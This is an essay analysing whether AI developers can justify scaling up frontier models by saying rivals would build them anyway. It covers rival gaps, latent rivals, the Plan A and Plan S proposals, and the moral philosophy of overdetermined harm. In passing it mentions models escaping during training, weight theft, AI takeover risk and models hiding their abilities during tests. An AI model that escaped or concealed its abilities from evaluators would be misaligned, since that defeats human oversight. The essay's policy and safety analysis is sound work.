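Some harms happen all at once instead of building up month by month. A model could escape during training, or someone could copy its weights overnight. Suppose each training run has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. How much of that expected harm the scale-up adds when there is a rival depends on whether the two developers' accidents have separate causes.

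The risk of theft is mostly separate for each developer, because each guards its own weights and each new model gives thieves another target. If a rival will train a similar model regardless, the first developer's decision to train one too raises the chance of at least one accident from 1 percent to almost 2 percent. The developer adds nearly a full percentage point even though it is replaceable in every other respect. In the original example, this lowers the net result from +6 to about −4 with a close rival, and from −14 to −24 for the sole project. Both fall by about 10 units because the existence of a rival does not reduce this part of the harm.

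Other accidents have a shared cause. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and there is a 1 percent chance that the method fails disastrously once a model reaches a certain size. If it has that flaw, the first developer to reach that size will have the accident. If a developer with a close rival doesn't scale up, the rival will probably run into the same flaw a few months later, so scaling up mostly makes the accident happen sooner. If a developer with no rivals doesn't scale up, it prevents the accident for the whole planning period. A developer that loses its rivals therefore goes from adding almost none of this risk to adding all of it.

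A developer that says its rivals would run the same risk needs to specify which of these it means. If the danger comes from the developer's own security or staff, a rival with the same weaknesses adds to the total danger, and the developer is still just as responsible for its own part.

### How closely rivals follow today

The four months in the example come from the best available measure of how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmark tests into a single Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

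Epoch used a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of score estimates made from random resamples of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also warned that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

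Companies that keep their weights private follow each other more closely. Epoch AI also measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. If a rival took seven weeks to replace a model, the advance would be only that long, and the experiment in the example would come out at about +8.

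But seven weeks is the time until a better model appears, and that model may come from the same company. Epoch's release dates show that three of the six longest leads ended this way, all at OpenAI. Its o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by about half a point. OpenAI therefore led for almost four months in 2025, which Epoch's data show as two leads of about two months each. Epoch counted any increase in score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful. The measure also errs in the other direction, because a rival can replace a model by matching it, but a lead ends only when another model scores higher.

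The turnover was also more regular than the exponential model predicts. With seventeen leaders in a little over two years, the average lead lasted about seven weeks, the same as the median. If lead lengths had followed an exponential distribution with that average, half the leads would have ended within about five weeks.

These numbers apply to one company deciding alone. If American companies slowed down together, the nearest rival would be in China, and the wait would be longer. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. A single L leaves out that range, which matters in the example because the net is +6 at four months and about −1.5 at fourteen.

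The answer also depends on the test. CAISI, the American government's center for evaluating AI models, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, which caused a sensation in January 2025. It says that no one actually used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading ones.

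A developer that excuses a particular danger by pointing to rivals needs to know how far behind they are on that danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in hacking tests, leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In October, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking.

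Even experts with inside knowledge can only give a range for how far behind a rival is. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Estimates of the overall gap can therefore go out of date quickly, though Amodei may still have been right about cyber capabilities, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and be much worse at hacking.

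### The gap if the leader stopped

A deeper problem is that all of these measurements record how long followers take to match a leader that keeps moving, while the advance depends on how long they would take if the leader stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December 2026 post, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what those developers get from the United States through smuggled chips, spying and training on American models' answers.

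Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives several reasons why following is easier than leading. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. Followers can also train their own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch thinks distillation can give a developer the effect of several times more computing power, though the evidence is patchy.

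A rival cannot copy a capability that nobody has reached yet. It can still learn from released models, but they are of limited help. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, and argues that China could not keep up without American help.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to quantify this help, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. It estimates that China is now six to seven months behind and would be about thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow like this. In the example, an L of six and a half months gives an advance of 6.3 months and a net result of +3.7, while an L of thirteen and a half months gives an advance of 11.2 months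 and a net result of −1.2. The rival is the same in both cases, but the experiment is worth doing only if the developer sets L to the gap it observes today.

The larger figure probably overstates the wait for the next model, since Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models. Epoch also doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, so a lack of chips may be what holds followers back most. Still, today's gap is partly a result of the leader's own releases, which makes it weaker proof that a rival would soon build the leader's next model.

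Policy can also lengthen L. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow from three to six months to as many as nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. In the example, a nine-month wait would leave a net result of only +1.6.

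Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", because a slowdown longer than their lead would let authoritarian states pull ahead. But the larger the lead, the more of the danger is the leaders' own doing. If export controls put China two years behind, American companies would have much more room to slow down, and it would be much harder for them to justify building their next model by saying that China would have built it anyway. The AI policy researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Without one, a government could keep citing the race as a reason not to slow down, however far ahead it was.

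A binding freeze would lengthen L more directly than export controls. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. He objects that an industry-wide freeze would keep that gap in place and let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. His concern is competition, but a freeze would affect the replaceability defense just as much, because while it lasted, a laboratory six months behind could not replace the leaders unless it secretly broke the rules.

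## When a project has no rival, and how rivals can return

A freeze on frontier training would leave the developers who obeyed it without rivals, but a laboratory that secretly broke the freeze could become one. A *latent rival* is an actor that is not competing now but could start, through secret work, theft or the end of an agreement. Whether a project has a monopoly depends on latent rivals as well as present competitors, and on how soon each latent rival could start competing.

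### Four degrees of monopoly

Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It has a temporary monopoly for about that year, even though it isn't the only project. If it trains a dangerous model now, it can truthfully say that the danger would have begun in a year anyway, but that doesn't excuse the danger during that year. If critics ask it to pause for six months, it can't reply that a rival would fill the gap, though it could say that about a five-year pause.

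Suppose that all the Western laboratories merge and China stays out. The merged project's nearest rival is months behind instead of weeks, and the project is responsible for more of the danger than any of the separate companies was. It still isn't a sole project. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* predicts that export controls on chips will delay China's arrival at the frontier but not prevent it. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also expected Chinese models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If both forecasts turned out wrong and China fell many years behind, the Western project would become a sole project without having changed.

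A joint regime between America and China is harder to classify because it may include many companies. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a version in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. They work in data centers that both governments monitor, below a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. A company training a model below the ceiling can still use the replaceability defense, since a competitor may train a similar one next month. But the governments can't use it to justify raising the ceiling. For that decision the regime is a sole project, provided that each government can catch the other cheating and no outsider could exceed the ceiling first.

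A single worldwide project is the clearest case of a project with no rival, but only if it really is worldwide. A state with enough chips that stays out, or one that joins but hides some of its chips, is a latent rival. If that rival would need fifteen years to catch up, the worldwide project still has no effective rival during any pause much shorter than that.

### Merging one side of a race

A merged Western project could pool its members' chips, which might put it so far ahead of China that the race hardly mattered, a possibility Forethought considered in its 2024 analysis. The larger America's lead, the less it needs to race, so speeding up now could let it slow down later, when the most dangerous systems are close to being built.

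Forethought then listed ways this could fail. China might merge its own projects in response, and do it faster and more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic, and might innovate less without domestic competitors. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the government had created the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment could be politically harder, even with a larger lead than the separate companies would have had.

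Forethought concluded that a merger's effect on racing was unclear, but its best guess was that a merger would intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. It called the analysis a rough research note and said it could be wrong if China lacked the chips to compete or America centralized surprisingly well. America's large advantage in computing power is some evidence that China would struggle, but Chinese developers have stayed close behind despite it, so it would be rash to assume a merger would leave them behind for good.

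In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticize a more ambitious plan, the "monopoly strategy", in which one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They object that rivals are unlikely to accept permanent inferiority and would probably sabotage the project first. This is a serious objection to seeking a monopoly, but it doesn't restore the replaceability defense, because a state that can wreck a data center but can't build the system inside it couldn't replace the project.

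If a Western merger causes China to speed up, the merged project can't simply cite China's pace as a reason to scale up, because the project is partly responsible for that pace.

### How a new rival could appear

The most obvious latent rival is a government that signs an agreement and cheats. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland wrote, has tried to estimate how well cheating would work. Alexander explains that most AI chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that inspectors could trace most of the others through chip companies' customer records. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the chips. If China hid all of the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to train a military AI, the group calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems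 build ever better AI systems.

Secret projects are so slow because they have so few chips. In one version of the calculation, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips when the world has about 200 million. The AI Futures Project estimates a chance of under 10 percent that such a project would stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and infers that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the group's blog disagreed, arguing that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down in the meantime. That may well make cheating more likely, but the defense depends on how fast the cheaters could move, which would stay the same. Nobody has tested any of these estimates. The team's follow-up, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, presents its model of secret projects as a current best guess and invites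 others to improve it.

A hidden project would also need fewer chips as methods improved. Alexander warns that an AI that needs a city-sized data center today may later need only hardware like a university's. An agreement that depends on counting chips would then stop working, because anyone could hide a few machines. He thinks governments could slow this trend without much sacrifice, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades.

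Rivals could return sooner if someone discovered a far more efficient way for machines to learn. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, one reader thought researchers would probably find such a method and publish it. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant saw a problem with this, because if only the two governments knew the method, each could run powerful systems in secret and neither could tell whether the other was doing so. Secrecy would then keep out small rivals, but the two governments would remain as very large ones.

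Profits can attract competitors too. Forethought argues that rising training costs would probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A commercial monopoly without legal protection would give investors a strong reason to fund a second project.

Agreements can also end. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia and America fell out over Ukraine and the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. An AI agreement might also be fragile because America and China want different things from it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks,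 while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A deal signed for such different reasons could fail when either government lost interest in the part it wanted.

How quickly a rival appears after that depends on what the agreement left in place. If the parties had only stopped training, they could start again within days. A reader of the same announcement proposed destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, the factories that make them, and the factories' equipment. The reader estimated that rebuilding them and training advanced AI again would take ten to twenty years.

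### Rivals that the scale-up creates

A thief is a different kind of latent rival, because a thief can steal only a model that already exists. Suppose a criminal group could never train a frontier model itself but could copy one from a careless laboratory. The group can get the next model's capability only if the sole project trains that model, and it may then be running the model a week later. The project therefore can't justify building the model by arguing that the group was about to have one. Theft is a risk of scaling up, and it shouldn't be included in the estimate of when someone else would have reached the same capability.

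Concentrating development in one project has mixed effects on this risk. Forethought notes that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. But it would also attract more serious and perhaps earlier attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies combined. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a national project built from existing components could have hidden Chinese tools for spying or sabotage deep inside its data centers, and replacing the suppliers would take years.

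A theft may also do much more damage than the value of the stolen model suggests. The AI Futures Project advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, even under an agreement, partly because a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion. In the group's default timeline, AI that outperforms the top human experts leads to superintelligence in only two months. A thief who stole the model at the start of those two months would skip the years of work that produced it.

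Theft can support the project's case for scaling up again only if someone steals its existing model and could develop it further without more help. That thief would be a real rival whether or not the project scaled up again. The project then has to estimate how long the thief would take to build the next model.

Members who leave a joint project take what they have learned with them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, shows how much this could matter under the AI Futures Project's proposal. America has about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040, apart from some chips that each country keeps in storage. Companies must publish their algorithms, so China catches up in algorithms too. If China left at that point, it would be a far more dangerous competitor than it was when it signed. Davidson still thinks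 the proposal reduces the risk of AI taking over more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

If a joint project scales up for fear that a member government might leave, that government gains knowledge it can take with it. Before the scale-up, it would have had to work out for itself how to build the next system. Afterwards, its own scientists would know how, because they helped build it. Sharing might still make governments less likely to leave, since a member that benefits fully from the project has less reason to start another. That is a good argument for sharing what the members already have, but a much weaker one for building something more dangerous to share.

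### Slow scaling or a full stop

*AI 2040*, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the subject of a long dispute over whether partners in an agreement should scale up at all. It describes how the group thinks the next fourteen years should go. In this scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the group's view this way: people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

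The group calls this Plan A. In it, America and China temporarily stop training new models, declare their chips and agree on inspections. From the early 2030s they raise the capability ceiling together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, they pause again and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. Plan S, which the group presents as a serious alternative, is to stop making frontier AI more capable.

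Alexander argues against going too slowly because the agreement may collapse, and he writes that it probably will if the partners do nothing for fifty years, leaving them back where they started. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips may also eventually be enough, and training keeps getting cheaper. He adds that the world faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

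Under the scenario's rule for choosing, people should prefer Plan S insofar as they expect the deal to be stable and think that scaling early in the deal would do little for safety or carry risks that outweigh its benefits. They should prefer Plan A if they think the deal is unstable and early scaling is helpful and safe. The scenario's authors expect that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so.

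This rule gives clear advice only when both answers point the same way. If the deal is shaky but early scaling would teach researchers little, the partners would do better to spend their limited time strengthening the deal than building a larger model. The risk of a returning rival makes useful research more urgent, but it doesn't increase what researchers would learn from scaling. If the deal is solid and scaling would teach them a lot, they have time to learn what they can from existing models first.

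The two plans are also more similar than their names suggest. The authors think the best versions of Plan S take into account that the deal will end one day, and would have the world stop for several years to think, then resume along a safer path. One of them wrote in the discussion of the announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it would be. In comments that Zvi reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AI on how to make superintelligence safe are likely to settle on wrong answers. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, proposes monitoring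 and enforcement to deal with governments that would build superintelligence anyway. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent for this.

The paper's best argument against stopping is that a secret project could take the lead while everyone else was stopped. This was a reply to readers who wanted to dismantle the chip industry, a version of Plan S that the paper says might be as good as Plan A or better. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more, but under Plan S it might be the most advanced project in the world. In the paper's scenario, negotiations over how to restart AI drag on into 2040 while the secret project's algorithms become ten or even a hundred times more efficient, until it is only a few years from automating AI research.

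The reader was less worried. Chips seem to wear out after about five years, and a secret project couldn't buy new ones. Spies would probably discover it, and governments that had blown up their own chip factories would be willing to bomb someone else's. The reader also thought a secret breakthrough would be more dangerous under Plan A, because the cheater could connect its AI to the enormous data centers and robot workforce that Plan A had built. The paper acknowledged that it wasn't obvious which result its own model would give.

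### Dry tinder

Davidson develops a similar worry in more detail. He compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates, then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire safely. Plan A holds back software progress while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra chips, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040, it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

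Algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but have to make them public, and the partners decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. As more countries and companies acquired the chips and know-how, more of them could set off an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first for fear that another would.

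The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. America would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If either country cheated, the other could shut down the cheater's chips and destroy its data centers.

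Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. They would have to detect the cheating almost at once, because the explosion might be over within several days, and destroy the chips before the cheater could defend them. He worries most that they would choose not to act. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own in return, and to make the punishment last it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the economy. A president who took office years after the deal might prefer to race.

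His alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let capability grow slowly through better software. Fewer chips would then be available if rivalry resumed. If the freeze went badly, the partners could build more chips later, which would be much easier than persuading countries to destroy chips they already had. But the approach has considerable disadvantages. Davidson concedes that adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, since developers can use large models whose written reasoning people can read. New software is also more likely than new hardware to leak to secret projects. In a follow-up, the Plan A team welcomes the idea of a version that limits computing power and notes that it would be easier to enforce.

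How much the tinder matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any such explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to control. He is sympathetic to the plan overall and isn't sure which way of scaling is safer.

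His objection weakens the argument from unstable deals, though. Plan A proposes scaling early because the deal may collapse, but the further the partners scale, the worse a collapse would be. An unstable deal is therefore a reason both to hurry the safety research and to avoid building up the chips. The instability can favor Plan A only if the research reduces the danger faster than the chips add to it, and nobody has shown that it would.

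### When a latent rival restores the defense

To use the replaceability defense, a sole project needs an estimate of when a rival would arrive. The mere possibility that someone is building in secret isn't enough, because that possibility always exists and the project could then never lose the defense. For most latent rivals, the estimate combines the time until the rival starts with the time it then needs to build the system.

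Suppose a joint project is considering a scale-up over a five-year horizon. Its members estimate that their agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and that a member who left would need two years to build the same system. A rival system would arrive within the five years only if the agreement collapsed in the first three, which has a probability of about 27 percent. On average, the scale-up would still bring the danger forward by about 4.6 of the five years, so the possibility of collapse excuses less than a tenth of the harm.

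If the chance of collapse is 30 percent each year and a rival then needs only six months to build, the average falls to about 2.7 years, and the latent rival now excuses nearly half. If the partners had dismantled the chip industry and rebuilding it took ten years, no collapse during the period could produce a rival in time, and the project would have no defense, however likely a collapse was.

These inputs need evidence. Missing chips, unexplained electricity use, refused inspections or a formal notice of withdrawal would be reasons to expect a rival sooner. A general remark that China can't be trusted would not, because it isn't evidence of how many chips China has hidden or how fast it could use them. Some rivals leave few traces, and a breakthrough in learning methods might leave none until someone used it. A project can include that risk, but it should estimate the probability and let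 others challenge the estimate.

Even good evidence of a rival justifies only as much of a lead as the project needs to respond. Suppose inspectors find a secret laboratory that is four years from developing a dangerous capability. If the project would need one year to build a similar system and another year to prepare defenses using that system, it can wait two years before starting. It may reasonably start a little earlier in case the estimate is wrong. But if the project could already defend itself against whatever the laboratory might build, the laboratory gives it no reason to scale up.

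Alexander's case for Plan A contains a deadline of this kind. He reasons that if a secret project needs more than a decade, the partners should get what they want from the deal before the decade is up. To know when to start the safety research, they also need to know how long it will take. If it takes five years, they have about five to spare, which they could spend studying existing models. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a fair reason to leave a generous margin, but the partners still have to justify the margin they choose. Otherwise they could use a rival ten years away to justify training a larger model this year.

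The project can also try to delay the rival instead of outrunning it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralized project set up a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements, including controls built into chips. Better inspections delay a rival without creating a new model that could be stolen. They may not be enough against a nuclear-armed government that refuses to stop, and Davidson's doubts about whether anyone would destroy a cheater's data centers apply here too. If enforcement has failed and the rival is close, the project is back in a race and can use the defense again for the months before the rival arrives.

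## The same excuse inside the project: staff, teams and later leaders

A project with no outside rivals still has people inside who could do each other's jobs. An engineer asked to start a dangerous training run can say that a colleague will start it if she refuses. A team can say the same about another team, and the project's leaders can say it about whoever will lead the project after them. All of these claims may be true, even though nobody would reach the capability during the period if the whole project chose not to pursue it.

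### An engineer and her colleagues

Suppose a sole project employs 100 engineers, any 20 of whom could train its next model. If one engineer refuses, she delays the training run by a few hours at most. Each of the 100 can truthfully say this, yet if they all refused, nobody would train the model. In the earlier example, the sole project brought the capability forward by 24 months, but adding up the delays each engineer would have caused by refusing alone gives a total close to zero.

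The arithmetic is correct. Each engineer's baseline includes what the other 99 will do, but the project's baseline can't, because their work is part of what the project is deciding whether to do. Glover's scientist could say that another applicant would take his weapons job, but the laboratory that was hiring could not use that excuse.

Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when there are more than enough causes to produce it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses such outcomes in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". In his simplest case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit thought an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. By that test neither shooter harms the victim, since he would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did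 anything wrong, and he answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

Parfit then had to explain who belongs to the group. If the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule sensibly excludes the project's cooks, but it is harder to apply to the engineers. Stopping the run would require 81 of them to be unwilling to do it, and any 81 would be enough, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit saw the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and he admitted that his rule needed an addition.

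Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. Parfit had stopped relying on the argument long before. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft in which he argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He explained that what you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do. Two people can therefore act wrongly together although neither acts wrongly alone, just as several people who are each weak may be strong together.

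That fits the engineer and the project well, but it applies only to what Parfit called objective wrongness, which depends on all the facts, including those the person doesn't know. In practice, people have to act on what they have reason to believe, and an engineer can rarely be certain that her colleagues will go ahead. On Parfit's view, if she would lose nothing by refusing, she should refuse as long as there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, since her refusal can't make things worse and might help.

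Even a very small chance can matter if the harm is large enough. Parfit said that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million. If the AI engineer's refusal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the training run, and the run has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, refusing would save one life on average.

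Refusing usually has a downside, though. The engineer may lose her job, and a less careful colleague may take it. A lone refusal could then make things slightly worse, so she has to predict what the others will do. She can also try to persuade them, and if she gets 80 colleagues to refuse with her, she stops the run. In 1984 Parfit argued that a person who has done the best she could alone may still have failed to do what she ought, if she could have persuaded her group to do something better. That point still holds after his change of mind, because persuading people is itself an act with effects.

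The moment people agree to take part may matter more than the moment they act. In Parfit's draft, if the two shooters agreed beforehand that both would shoot, neither would have done it without the other's agreement, so each helped cause the other's shot. Engineers who say at a planning meeting that they are willing to train a model may likewise make the training run happen, even if each could easily be replaced by the day it starts. Scientists at Los Alamos had to decide whether to stay in a project that would probably continue without them.

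The engineer might still be responsible for what she did even if her refusal would change nothing. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) examines whom to blame when large organizations do serious damage. Thompson calls "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. He observes that officials use it more than private individuals do because it is more likely to be true inside an organization. But if one member may use it, so may everyone who could have replaced her, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been available. The 20 engineers who train the model are causes by this test, because the project would have needed all of them if the 80 spare engineers had not been available.

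An engineer who helped cause a model to exist is not responsible for everything it later does. Thompson recommends describing outcomes precisely. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but it is much easier to find out who skipped the usual safety precautions. Similarly, no single person may be to blame for the existence of the project's model, but it may be clear that one manager started the run before the security check was finished.

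*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original appeal to the consequences of a group of acts and suggests that wrongness in overdetermined cases depends on people's intentions. On this view, an engineer who joins the run to watch for signs of deception might be acting permissibly, while a colleague who does the same work for a bonus might not be. This could matter a great deal to the engineers, but it helps the project less. The project's act is not overdetermined, so the harm depends on what it does, however good its intentions are.

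### Two teams and their director

Merging competing companies might not end the racing, since Forethought points out that teams within a single project could still race. Suppose two teams both want to train a larger model to find out whether it hides its abilities during tests. Each expects the other to train one soon and says that its own would be safer. These are the first two premises of the replaceability defense, and one or both may be true in this case.

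Their director hears the argument from both teams but can't use it herself, because she can stop them both. If she approves one team's run because the other team would have gone ahead, she is relying on a run that could happen only with her permission. She has to compare the proposed run with allowing neither, and with any other work she could assign, such as answering the question with a smaller model.

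The director can keep some competition between teams. Forethought notes that rival companies have a reason to scrutinize each other's systems, an advantage that a merger may lose. She could preserve some of it by rewarding each team for finding flaws in the other's work and giving no credit for finishing first.

A director may have formal authority over her teams but little control over what they do. If they would ignore a ban and train the model at night on spare chips, she could correctly say that it would exist whatever she ordered. But Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing that particular mistake, so long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A director who promotes whoever trains the strongest model should expect people to cut corners. Thompson holds people responsible if they had the knowledge and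 authority to change a badly designed organization and failed to. And if a director can't stop her own staff from training a model without permission, she has little reason to think she can keep the finished model secure.

The director might instead blame the people above her, who would fire her if she refused and appoint someone more willing. She is then in much the same position as the engineer. Thompson thinks that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. He suggests that government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a director ordered to scale up could refuse to begin until the model's weights were properly protected.

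The excuse fails for whoever can stop every team without being overruled. In a national project that might be a president, and in an international one it might be a council of governments. If nine governments decide by majority and seven vote for a scale-up, each of the seven can still make the excuse that the motion would have passed without its vote. Parfit writes in his draft that a group's decision consists only of its members' decisions, combined according to the group's rules. The council is not a separate person who made the decision, and the seven governments can't point to anyone outside it who would have approved the scale-up in their place.

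### Professor Procrastinate

Leaders who can stop every team today may still expect the project to scale up later, because a successor will do it or because they will eventually give in to pressure themselves. Suppose the head of a sole project expects this to happen in six months. In the earlier example, scaling up had a net result of −14 over 24 months. If she treats the later scale-up as something that would have happened anyway, scaling up now brings it forward by only six months instead of 24, and the net result rises to +4, provided that nobody would have made the finding later. The result is the same whether she is predicting her successor's conduct or her own.

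Ethicists have long disputed whether people may treat their own future failings as fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the dispute using Professor Procrastinate, a character who first appeared in a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. The best-known treatment is Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks a professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. If she declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. The puzzle is whether the professor should agree, given that she is able to write the comments but would choose not to if she agreed.

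*Actualists* say no, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if the person did it. If the professor agreed, the student would end up with nothing. *Possibilists* say yes, because they think a person should do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her, and the professor could agree and then write the comments.

A sole project would be in the professor's position if it planned to train one larger model and then stop for two years to study it. Suppose following that plan would be best, not training the model second best, and training it and immediately using it to build the next one worst. If the leaders would in fact go straight on to build the next model, actualists would say they should not train the first. Possibilists would say they should train it and then stop, because they are able to.

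The answers are reversed when a leader says that the project will scale later anyway. In this case, the best course is to keep waiting while researchers learn from existing models, the second best is to train the larger model carefully today, and the worst is to wait a year and then train it in a hurry. If the project would hurry next year, an actualist would scale now and a possibilist would wait. So neither view favors scaling in general. But an actualist leader has to predict all of her project's failings. If she expects it to lose patience next year, she should also ask whether it would be patient enough to study the new model after training it.

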